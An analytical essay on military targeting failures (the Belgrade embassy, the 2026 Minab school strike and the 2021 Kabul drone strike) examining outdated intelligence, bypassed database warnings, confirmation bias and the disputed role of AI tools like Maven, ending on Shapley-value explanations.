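The reviewers also had no record of how the officer had located the target. CIA officials considered the nomination at three meetings without discussing the method, and the package sent to the military contained no warning about it. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was right. Their database check compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered, which Tenet called a "circular process". Hamre said that senior officers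 would have questioned the location if the folder had named the method. He was speaking in hindsight, but the approval process did not normally examine how analysts had located a target, so an officer would have needed some prompt to ask.

One intelligence officer who had no part in choosing the target heard of the nomination by chance. He doubted it because he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he telephoned an officer at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him. He did not pass it on before leaving for a training course, and did not know that the building was already on the target list.

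He returned on the afternoon of 7 May and learned that the strike was planned for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and by the time he reached another, the aircraft was on its way. The officers in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. Nobody involved suspected that it was an embassy. Recollections of the calls differ, and the House committee's chairman thought there had probably been a simple miscommunication.

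He raised his doubt by telephone, so who heard it depended on who answered. If someone had put a note in the target folder on 4 May saying that the location was in dispute, anyone who opened the folder before the strike would have seen it. The information he remembered was right, even though it was several years older than the coordinates from April. A program that always ranks newer information higher would have selected the April coordinates. Decay measures the chance that a correct fact has stopped being true, so it does not account for a new fact that was wrong from the start.

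### What US doctrine requires before a strike

Hamre suggested that target folders should describe how analysts located the target, with higher standards for city offices than for something as distinctive as an oil refinery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards now require analysts to record the method and source behind new coordinates, and set rules for how current the intelligence must be.

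The main rule uses the intelligence cut-off date, the date up to which analysts have taken new information into account. Each command sets its own limit on how old that date may be. Every target on its lists must have a current description of what it does for the adversary, supported by information within the limit. If a target passes the limit, staff must remove it from the list and notify the official who validates targets. The target should then be vetted and validated again before it returns to the list.

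This is a real expiry rule, and it applies to the fact that matters most. But the standards give no maximum age, so a command could choose 90 days or several years. A command with thousands of targets has a reason to choose a long limit, because every expired target means more work for the agencies that vet targets. The standards also do not specify what counts as support, so a new image of the roof might be enough.

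Until a target expires, staff should monitor it continually but vet it again only if someone observes a significant change in its function. This saves effort, but a change that no one observes won't trigger new vetting. Other parts of the file have fixed review intervals. Staff must recheck target graphics every five years when planning ahead of a conflict, and should review the target lists for existing war plans at least every three years. If 5% of buildings changed function each year, about 22% would have a new function by the five-year check.

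In a crisis, staff must recheck all relevant graphics as quickly as possible before operations begin. The same standards warn that routine intelligence production may stop or slow during a crisis, so fewer analysts could be available when the checks are needed.

Whatever limit a command sets, the law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, argues that this duty requires reasonably current data. It also argues that US doctrine requires targeting officers to review intelligence from all sources instead of accepting an inherited database label. Feasibility depends on the time and resources available, so an officer with weeks to prepare a strike on a fixed building has to do more checking than one with minutes to stop a moving truck.

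The currency limit covers target lists. The no-strike list is separate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff leave its detailed rules to another instruction. A command could therefore keep all its listed targets within the limit and still check them against a no-strike list that has an embassy's old address.

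## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school's building had once belonged to the adjacent naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The missiles seem to have hit the building that staff selected, but the record of its purpose was years out of date. This differs from the Belgrade strike, where staff had located the wrong building.

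The US government has not officially accepted responsibility. President Donald Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The physical evidence points strongly to the United States. According to Airwars (2026), munitions experts identified remnants photographed at the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the US is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike".

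What happened inside the US military is much less certain, because almost all the accounts come from officials who spoke anonymously. Several outlets agree on the main points, but their sources may overlap. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military had used outdated data. Later that day, the Reuters report *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited two unnamed sources, and The Washington Post (2026) cited two, possibly the same people, who gave a similar account.

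The newspapers may also be relying on the same report. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times article but mentions the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) reply to Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have been reprinting a Bloomberg story.

### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. Reuters, which Airwars quotes, saw the coloured walls in images from as early as 2018 and found the school's website and a local business listing. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard, according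 to *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, the Turkish outlet Harici's summary of a CNN report.

The school remained close to the base. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) places both within the same outer walls and reports that some pupils were children of officers who worked there. Cooper testified that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). That may accurately describe the wider site, but a school does not become a lawful target just because it is beside a military base that is one.

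A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Bloomberg reported that the analyst had recorded changes at the site, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The exact wording of the note matters because a later reader could have missed the significance of "new wall and entrance" but not of "school".

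Few people saw the note. The analyst had used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) asked for an analysis of why the analyst's concerns "were ignored". On the published evidence, the people who approved the strike never received the note, so they could not have ignored it.

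### The warnings in MIDB and MARS

The official target database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The DIA runs it and is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System. The replacement is years behind schedule, so official targeting data still came from MIDB when the war began. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

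Press reports give this picture of what each system contained:

| System | Role | What it reportedly showed |
|---|---|---|
| MIDB | Official target database | A military site, with information over ten years old and a warning to update it before use |
| MARS | Planned replacement | A warning to update the information before use |
| The analyst's tool | No link to the official database | The changes noticed in 2019 |

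No published account suggests that MIDB or MARS listed the building as a school. The reports differ on what the old record covered. The New York Times' sources said that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the school building itself as a military target. CNN's account, as Harici relays it, concerns an old record for the IRGC facility next to the school. Both could be true if a label originally applied to the whole compound had carried over to the school building. In that case, an analyst who confirmed that the base was still active would have appeared to confirm the school as a target too.

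### Approval and the strike

Before the war, analysts were trying to update thousands of records and ran out of time. According to CNN's sources, they started with moving targets that commanders were likely to strike early and sites that posed an immediate threat to US forces. They gave fixed sites a lower priority and did not get to the one beside the school.

It made sense for the analysts to work in this order, since a truck's position goes out of date in hours. But commanders could have waited to strike the fixed sites until someone had checked them, because a building would still be there a few days later. An active cruise missile base might have been too dangerous to leave alone, but in that case analysts should have made its record one of the first they updated.

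Automated messages in the database warned that some of the intelligence was years old and needed revalidation. Staff could still add a flagged target to a strike list if a senior officer approved it. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. According to a later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment on the claim.

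Neither the wording of the warnings nor the number of records that carried one is public. If most fixed sites had the same warning, it would have done little to help an officer find the few whose use had changed. Checking them all might still have been feasible. Suppose 1,000 sites had warnings and an analyst needed 15 minutes to compare an old image of each with a new one. The work would take 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 21 analysts. Correcting the records would take longer, but analysts would only need to do that for the sites that had changed.

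Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from the DIA's data. The New York Times reports that when such data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators could not yet explain why nobody had done so. It is also unclear whether Central Command requested vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder called it unthinkable to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

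Accounts conflict on when the school was hit on 28 February. US officials said strikes across Iran began at 9.45am local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). A Minab resident told the organisation that school staff started calling parents at around 10am. At 10.15 Iranian state media announced that schools were closing. The provincial governor said the missiles struck the school at 10.45, but an injured teacher remembered the first one hitting at about 11.16, and an Iranian news site gave 11.20. The later times fit better with the first social media posts, which appeared shortly after 11.30, and with a mother's recollection that the school phoned her at 11.08.

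Most accounts describe two missiles, although an education ministry spokesman said there were three. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of children to the prayer room for safety after the first missile, and that the second hit that area. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings across the compound.

### How many people died

| Source of the figure | Total dead | Children |
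|---|---|---|
| Airwars, October 2026 | 157–168 | 123–125 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Iranian state media, as reported by the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, as reported by Stewart and Ali | More than 175 | Not given |
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, as reported by Ali and Stewart | Not given | 150 students |
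| Bloomberg, as reported by Калинин | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Airwars has the best-documented figure, because it identified 157 of the dead by name. It also found independent sources for 152 of the 156 people on the prosecutor's list. The prosecutor's total replaced an earlier official figure of 168 and includes a six-month-old foetus.

The number 168 seems to have changed meaning as it spread. The prosecutor treated it as the earlier count of all the dead, whereas CNN used it for the children alone and counted another 14 adults. Bloomberg's figure of 123 children matches Airwars' and may come from it, so the two should not count as separate confirmation.

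### Explanations for the mistake

Four explanations have emerged, and all of them may be partly right.

| Explanation | Main reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The DIA's record was out of date | The New York Times, March | Why nobody checked it before the strike |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings | CNN, July | Why earlier reviews had not corrected the record |
| The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff | Associated Press and CNN, July | Whether a full staff would have checked this site |
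| Some staff expected Maven to flag bad data | Bloomberg, September | Whether Maven could do so, and what it displayed |

Other priorities may explain why the record stayed wrong for so long. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, but that a command still had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

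Staff cuts reduced Central Command's team of specialists in preventing civilian casualties from ten people to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike. Hegseth also shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that had been updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there and one of the few insiders to speak under his own name, told the Associated Press that the updates stopped.

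But Bryant also said the no-strike list was known to be out of date when he worked there, before the cuts. The school's fence dates from 2016 at the latest, and Congress did not direct the creation of the office until late 2022. The cuts therefore removed a chance to catch the mistake but did not cause it, and even ten specialists might not have checked this site among thousands.

### The dispute over AI's role

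Soon after the strike, critics suggested that AI had selected the school. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask about the use of AI in the Iran strikes. Maven was an obvious system to suspect, as was Claude, the language model it used at the time.

In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed humans rather than AI. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", meaning one chosen in advance, and had probably come from a list US staff had compiled over decades. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

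Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software can compare far more images than people can, and a simple internet search could have found the school. This is plausible if somebody assigns the software that task. People would normally have reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed anything odd. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for one.

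The wrong label at Minab was apparently already in a database, so Maven's error rate in recognizing objects in images may have little bearing on the strike. Air Force Times cites old Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts.

Bloomberg's September report raised a different possibility, that people had relied on Maven to catch the mistake. US officials said some Central Command staff had expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary, lists excessive reliance on AI among the causes Pentagon investigators found. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence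 its software had caused the strike.

Palantir's reply is consistent with what the officials said. The company may never have promised such a check, but staff may have assumed that a program that combines so many feeds also reconciles them. To decide who was at fault, an investigator would need to know what Palantir and the Pentagon had told users about the software, and whether it had ever flagged old records.

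Bloomberg's account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If MIDB and MARS were already warning that the records were old, nobody needed Maven to discover it. Maven may have lost the warnings when it imported the records, so that they never appeared on its screen, or it may have displayed them and officers dismissed them. The staff who relied on Maven may also have been different people from the commanders who saw the warnings. The published reports do not establish which explanation is correct.

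Maven could have contributed in other ways even if people put the base on the list. Klare reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign, so it may have moved the base up the list. Lawfare argues that bad data probably led to the strike, but that AI can spread the effects of bad data with unprecedented speed and scale. A command that can process 1,000 targets a day may want more of them than its analysts can check. Maven would then be part of the reason for the rush, although commanders still chose the pace.

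Nobody outside the investigation seems to know whether Maven ranked this target, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or what the approving officer had on screen.

### Which information was lost

The databases, at least, kept the age of the record. If CNN's sources are right, the systems displayed a warning and senior officers approved the strikes anyway. Better source attribution would have helped only if it had changed their decision, for example by showing them a recent picture of the yard next to the warning. A rule that blocked approval until somebody had looked at a new image would have been a stronger safeguard.

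The analyst's note was in a separate tool, so an approving officer could have opened every report linked to the official record without finding it. This loss had happened seven years before the strike, so it did not depend on haste or bad judgment on the day.

Repeated reviews may have made the old label look better supported than it was. Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after 2019, and The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. If each reviewer started from the existing label, the reviews all depended on one old observation.

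The age of the images does not fully explain the failure either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that they were seven years old, but images from 2019 should already have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the coloured walls. Whoever used them may have checked only that the building was still standing, or may not have compared them with earlier images. Iran International reports that Amnesty concluded US authorities could and should have known the building was a school.

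The origin of the label was also unclear. In March, investigators did not fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer information. They may have learned this since, but with an adequate record of sources, they could have answered both questions within minutes.

### The unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit the intended target. Cohen's sources said these stages indicated US responsibility. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

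A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of Central Command and of any agency with a role in the strike. This is a reasonable argument for excluding the DIA, which had supplied the label. But in April the general who led the investigation submitted the findings to Central Command, which had planned and carried out the strike and has held them for review since. The official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years.

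In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings and a plan to prevent a similar strike. Kaine separately asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens to the target after they report them. He requested answers by 14 August, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any.

Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Minab report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December 2026.

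## The August 2021 drone strike on Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US strike team misidentified a target within about eight hours while watching it on live video, whereas the wrong label on the school in Minab had been in a database for years. The team believed that a white Toyota Corolla was carrying a bomb meant for the city's airport, and a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car in a family courtyard, killing ten civilians. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer for the California aid group Nutrition and Education International (NEI) and was bringing home water.

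The public record is fuller than for most drone strikes. General Frank McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, went through the day almost minute by minute in a briefing on 17 September, and the command published the transcript (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The command's own investigation stayed secret until the journalist Azmat Khan obtained 66 partly redacted pages, which she describes in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (2023). Khan had sued because the agencies missed the legal deadlines for answering her requests, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Khan v. US Department of Defense*. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a separate review, whose findings take up one page in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Reporters had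 already retraced Ahmadi's movements for The New York Times' *Times Investigation*, using video and interviews with more than a dozen relatives and colleagues.

### What the strike team knew before the car appeared

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate. McKenzie said that in the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some corroborating and some conflicting. Most came from signals intelligence and some from human sources. The reports indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, was using a particular compound in Kabul and that its next attack would involve a white Corolla. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reapers were watching the compound.

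These reports may have been largely right. The next day somebody fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota, about 200 metres from the compound. According to Janes, Said told reporters that he had no reason to question the intelligence, and that its correlation with a specific house and car was probably what "broke down". The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes him as saying that the military never tracked the Corolla it should have been looking for. Each report could therefore have earned a good source grade without having anything to do with Ahmadi.

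The compound may have been the wrong house. McKenzie called it "very definitely associated with ISIS-K", but reporters found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss, whose family had lived there for more than 40 years. *Midnight's Victims* (Gregory, 2023) collects the interviews. The boss said he had been suspicious of a new tenant next door, behind a shared wall, and had reported him to the Afghan intelligence service. Analysts later considered whether the neighbour's house was the real safe house.

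A white Corolla was also a weak identifier. In 2013 the head of Kabul's traffic police told the news agency AFP that Corollas made up 80% of the city's 700,000 vehicles. If one in five of those was white, 112,000 cars fitted the description, or 16% of the city's vehicles. On that assumption, if a house receives five ordinary visitors by car in a day, there is a 58% chance that at least one arrives in a white Corolla, whether or not anybody inside the house is planning an attack.

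### Ahmadi's day from the air and on the ground

The middle column below follows McKenzie's timeline. The last column comes from Ahmadi's colleagues and family and from a security camera at the NEI office.

| Time | What the drone crews saw | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8.52am | The Corolla stops at the compound, and two men get out and receive a bag | Collecting his boss's laptop |
| 9.05am | It picks up another man, who is carrying a bag | Giving a colleague a lift to work |
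| 9.35am | Three men enter a building | Arriving at the NEI office |
| 11.19am | They unload bags and jugs, then drive away | Leaving on errands, which took him to a bank and a Taliban-held police station |
| 12.11pm | The car stops outside an office building until 1.27pm | Still on errands |
| 2.00pm | It returns to the 9.35am building, where men load the boot before leaving at 3.47pm | Filling containers with water from a hose and loading them with a guard |
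| 4.11pm | It starts dropping off passengers, the last at 4.39pm | Taking colleagues home |
| 4.51pm | It backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches | Arriving home, where children run out to meet him |
| 4.53pm | The missile hits the car | |

McKenzie said the team fired then because the car was closer to the airport than it had been all day and was stationary, which the team thought would reduce the risk to civilians. He said the commander of the strike cell had the authority to fire. The Washington Times (2021) quotes Said as the source for its report that Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, made the final decision. The published findings do not seem to describe what the approving officer had read or had on screen.

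### What each input was worth

The strike team had a great deal of raw reporting. Most of its observations were accurate, but the team made mistakes in interpreting them.

| Input | What it established by itself | What analysts took it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of a white Corolla | Attackers planned to use a very common car | This Corolla was theirs |
| Reports about a safe house | ISIS-K was probably using a building in the area | A car that stopped at this house was part of the plot |
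| The bag | One man gave another a bag | It matched intelligence about how ISIS-K had bombed the airport |
| The loading | Men put containers in a car, with care | The containers held explosives |
| The route | The car made several stops | The driver was trying to evade surveillance |
| The man at the house | Someone met the car and shut the gate | He was a co-conspirator |

The investigation pages show how analysts reached some of these conclusions. They judged a package to be explosives "based on the careful handling and size of the material", although people also handle heavy containers of water carefully. They called the route "erratic" and thought it fitted ISIS-K's instructions to avoid security cameras. One official told investigators that he thought the house was a staging location largely because someone shut the gate immediately and someone ran across the courtyard.

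A real report from another source made the interpretation seem more plausible. At about 11.20am, as the men were unloading the Corolla, US forces received sensitive intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies. By itself, the report established only that someone in the city was delivering something. McKenzie mentioned the two events together in his account, so the team probably connected them too. But a car used for work all day is often loaded or unloaded, so the report could have matched several of its stops.

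### Confirmation bias as a failure of corroboration

The loading, the route and the man at the gate were separate events, unlike Curveball's hundred reports, which had a common origin. But analysts saw each event as sinister because they believed the car belonged to ISIS-K. If that belief was wrong, all three interpretations would be wrong, so they could not corroborate one another.

When asked how long it took to confirm the target, McKenzie said that over a day "you begin to build probabilities", and that the "cumulative force" of the intelligence and the car's position led to the decision. A hypothetical calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the stop at the compound gave the Corolla a 20% chance of being the attackers' car, and analysts then added four observations: the unloading, the loading, the route and the man at the gate.

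| Likelihood ratio of each observation | Combined ratio | Probability that it is the attackers' car |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

A ratio of 3 might be right for "men load explosives" if the analysts had recognised explosives, but they had seen men carefully loading containers. If that happens at 60% of stops by attackers and 50% of stops by aid workers, its ratio is 1.2. The difference between 34% and 95% comes entirely from recording the interpretation instead of the observation.

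One way to catch this is to ask how analysts would have read the opposite observation. They counted an indirect route as evidence of a bomb, but a direct drive towards the airport would surely have alarmed them more. Under Bayes' rule, the two routes cannot both raise the probability of a bomb. If attackers are more likely than commuters to take an indirect route, they are less likely to take a direct one, so a direct route must lower the probability. An analyst who would count either route as support therefore learns nothing from the route the driver chose.

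Watching for longer does not solve the problem, and in this case it mostly gave the team more material to misread. McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had followed the car for eight hours while checking what it saw against the intelligence. But if an ordinary car has a 30% chance of doing something odd-looking at each stop, it has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in seven stops.

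A second day of surveillance might have been more useful. Ahmadi drove colleagues to and from the office on workdays, so observers would probably have seen the same passengers at the same places, which would be unusual for someone transporting a bomb. McKenzie said in the same briefing that there was no time to develop this kind of "pattern of life" because the threat was imminent.

The expectation of another attack made an innocent explanation harder to see. Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies the drone programme, told The Intercept that after the airport bombing and the president's warnings of another, "everyone is primed to look for another car bomb".

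The fireball after the missile hit was treated as further evidence that the target was correct. On 1 September General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was reasonable to conclude from the secondary explosions that the car had held explosives, Good Morning America reported. But the Times reporters found only one dent in a nearby gate and no blown-out walls, according to VOA. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was gas from a propane tank just behind the car. If so, the explosion was not evidence of who was driving.

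### The contrary evidence and who had it

Some of it was in the strike team's own video. The crews saw men take jugs out of the car at the NEI office in the morning. Gregory asks whether these were the same jugs, then empty, that Ahmadi filled that afternoon. If so, an analyst who compared the two scenes might have wondered why bombers would bring empty jugs to an office and leave with full ones. The car also stopped at a Taliban checkpoint. This was weak evidence against a bomb, because ISIS-K and the Taliban are enemies but a driver can't always avoid a checkpoint.

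The car spent more than three and a half hours at the office of an American aid group, and the strike team apparently didn't know what the building was. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls this a remarkable failing after the U.S. had spent 20 years in the city. The building's identity was probably the most valuable missing fact, because it offered an ordinary explanation for the passengers, the bags and the loading.

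Khan reports that, according to one person investigators interviewed, new intelligence before the strike indicated that the attack on the airport would not happen until the next day. If that information had reached the approving officer, it would have weakened the case for firing immediately, but the team was worried about losing the car.

The CIA was also watching, through a drone that the military did not control, and saw children, possibly in the car, moments before the impact. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency sent an urgent warning just after the launch, too late. Its analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell. The released pages recommend better coordination but do not mention that the CIA had seen children.

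Said confirmed that the military's own footage also showed children in the courtyard two minutes before the launch, but insisted that this was "100 percent not obvious" to someone who was not looking for them. He later told The New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. Just Security asks why nobody in the cell was assigned to look for children.

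Children in the courtyard were a strong reason to hold fire, but they would not have shown that Ahmadi was innocent, since an attacker can have children around him. Better communication with the CIA could therefore have stopped this strike while leaving the team convinced that it had found a bomber. The identity of the office did bear on whether he was an attacker.

### The deaths and the first official statements

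CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in conflict, lists the ten dead as Ahmadi, his sons Zamir, Faisal and Farzad, his cousin Naser, and five younger children, Arwin, Benyamin, Hayat, Malika and Somaya. Seven were children, and Hayat was two years old. Naser had worked as a contractor for the US military and seems to have been the man in the courtyard whom the team took for a co-conspirator.

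Members of the strike team heard within 20 minutes that there might be civilian casualties. Within about three hours, analysts who had reviewed the video frame by frame concluded that the missile had killed three children, and an officer told Donahue and another senior commander. In its first statement that day, Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian deaths. A later update said civilians might have been killed but did not mention the children.

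On 1 September Milley called the strike "righteous" and said that at least one of the dead was an ISIS facilitator. Even after reporters from two newspapers had found no evidence of explosives, a senior official told NPR (2021) that Central Command still believed the target was legitimate. McKenzie admitted the mistake a week later and apologised.

The first review may have had the same fault as the targeting. The military already believed it had stopped a bomber and treated the fireball as proof. The reporters started from Ahmadi's colleagues and the office camera, which were independent of the strike team's interpretation.

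### Official findings on law, bias and communication

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike. He concluded that those involved had sincerely but wrongly believed the car was an imminent threat, and that "execution errors", confirmation bias and communication failures had together caused the deaths. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes his description of an "aggregate process breakdown". He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* quotes him as saying that the strike team's conclusion "was not unreasonable. It just turned out to be incorrect."

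The team acted under self-defence rules that required "reasonable certainty", a lower standard than the near certainty required for many other strikes. Said's legal finding therefore does not mean that the evidence was strong.

Lt. Gen. Said also found that the information had been available to the strike team. "They had the same data," he said in Vergun's *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*, but they had hours to absorb it, while he had weeks. That explanation is partly fair, but Said also knew the outcome, which makes it much easier to recognize an aid worker in the footage.

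His three recommendations were to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, to share information better during an operation, and to review how teams check for civilians before a strike. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed a "red team" of people in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions. Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* quotes the sort of question he had in mind: "what is it exactly that we're looking at?"

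That would have been a good question to ask about the containers. But somebody who sits in the same room, hears the same warnings and reads "explosives" in the log may come to share the team's view. A red team would be more independent if it saw the video before it heard the theory, and more useful if it could look up addresses. Said thought that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). Another reason for caution is that analysis of competing hypotheses, which has the same aim, has had mixed results.

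In August 2022 the Pentagon announced a plan to prevent civilian deaths. The plan included training on cognitive bias and a system to reduce misidentification. The Pentagon was still developing the policy in January 2023, and later cut much of its staff working on civilian harm.

### The decision not to discipline anyone

Said left questions of discipline to the commanders. McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, reviewed his findings and recommended no punishment. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation in December 2021. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said the case for personal accountability was not strong enough (Inquirer News, *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

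Steven Kwon, the founder of NEI, asked how the military could take ten lives and "hold no one accountable in any way". Hina Shamsi, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who represented the families, said after the investigation pages were released that military personnel "saw what they wanted to see". The Pentagon had said it would consider payments to the family, but by January 2023 none of Ahmadi's relatives had received money from the US government.

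Zenko, by contrast, argued that investigators had made similar recommendations after earlier strikes without addressing the real problem, which is usually how intelligence is assessed. Punishing one officer would not have fixed that, and might have made others less willing to record their doubts. But if nobody is responsible for the step from "containers" to "explosives", the next team has little reason to take more care with it.

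### Implications for fusion software

People combined the evidence for the Kabul strike, and no published finding blames an AI system for the error. The Pentagon's summary attributes the wrong assessment mainly to the "interpretation of intelligence" and of the movements the team observed. The case therefore provides no error rate for machine fusion and cannot show whether software would have done better or worse.

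The strike shows how inputs can be wrong even when their sources are recorded. If analysts enter their interpretations of video, such as "explosives loaded", "evasive route" and "co-conspirator", into a fusion program, the program will count three pieces of support. Complete source attribution would link each entry to a real video clip with the correct time, but an officer who checked only the links would miss the errors.

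As with deliberate deception, removing one input at a time would not reveal the problem. Suppose the Corolla had a 1% chance of being the attackers' car before it stopped at the compound, and the stop raised this to 20%. The four observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, then raise it to 95%. If an officer asks the program to leave out the stop, it will start from 1%, multiply the odds by the same 81 and return 45%, so the case would still appear fairly strong. But nobody would have called the containers explosives without the stop at the compound, and the correct probability would be close to 1%.

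To handle this correctly, the software would have to store the observation separately from the interpretation and record what the analyst already believed when interpreting it. If the link to the compound were removed, "explosives" could then be removed with it, while "five men load a box" stayed in the file. A different analyst who didn't know about the plot could also label the clip.

A vision model that examines each clip separately might provide such a blind label with little effort, since its input would not include information about the bombing or the safe house. A model that receives the car's whole history, or a language model that summarises the team's log, would lack this advantage. Software might have helped more with the simpler task of looking up the address where the car had spent so much of the day, if somebody had entered the aid group's office in the database.

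## Whether model explanations can show which source mattered

Developers use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to try to show which inputs drove the model's score. Keeping every raw report does not show this. An officer might want to know what the model used, what the evidence supports, or whether the nomination would still be justified if one source proved worthless. These questions can have different answers, and an officer cannot answer all three with a single method.

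### Shapley values

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. When developers apply his method to a model, the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output.

The calculation puts the inputs in some order, adds them one at a time and notes how much the output changes when input i arrives. It then averages that change over every possible order:

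φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set S, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

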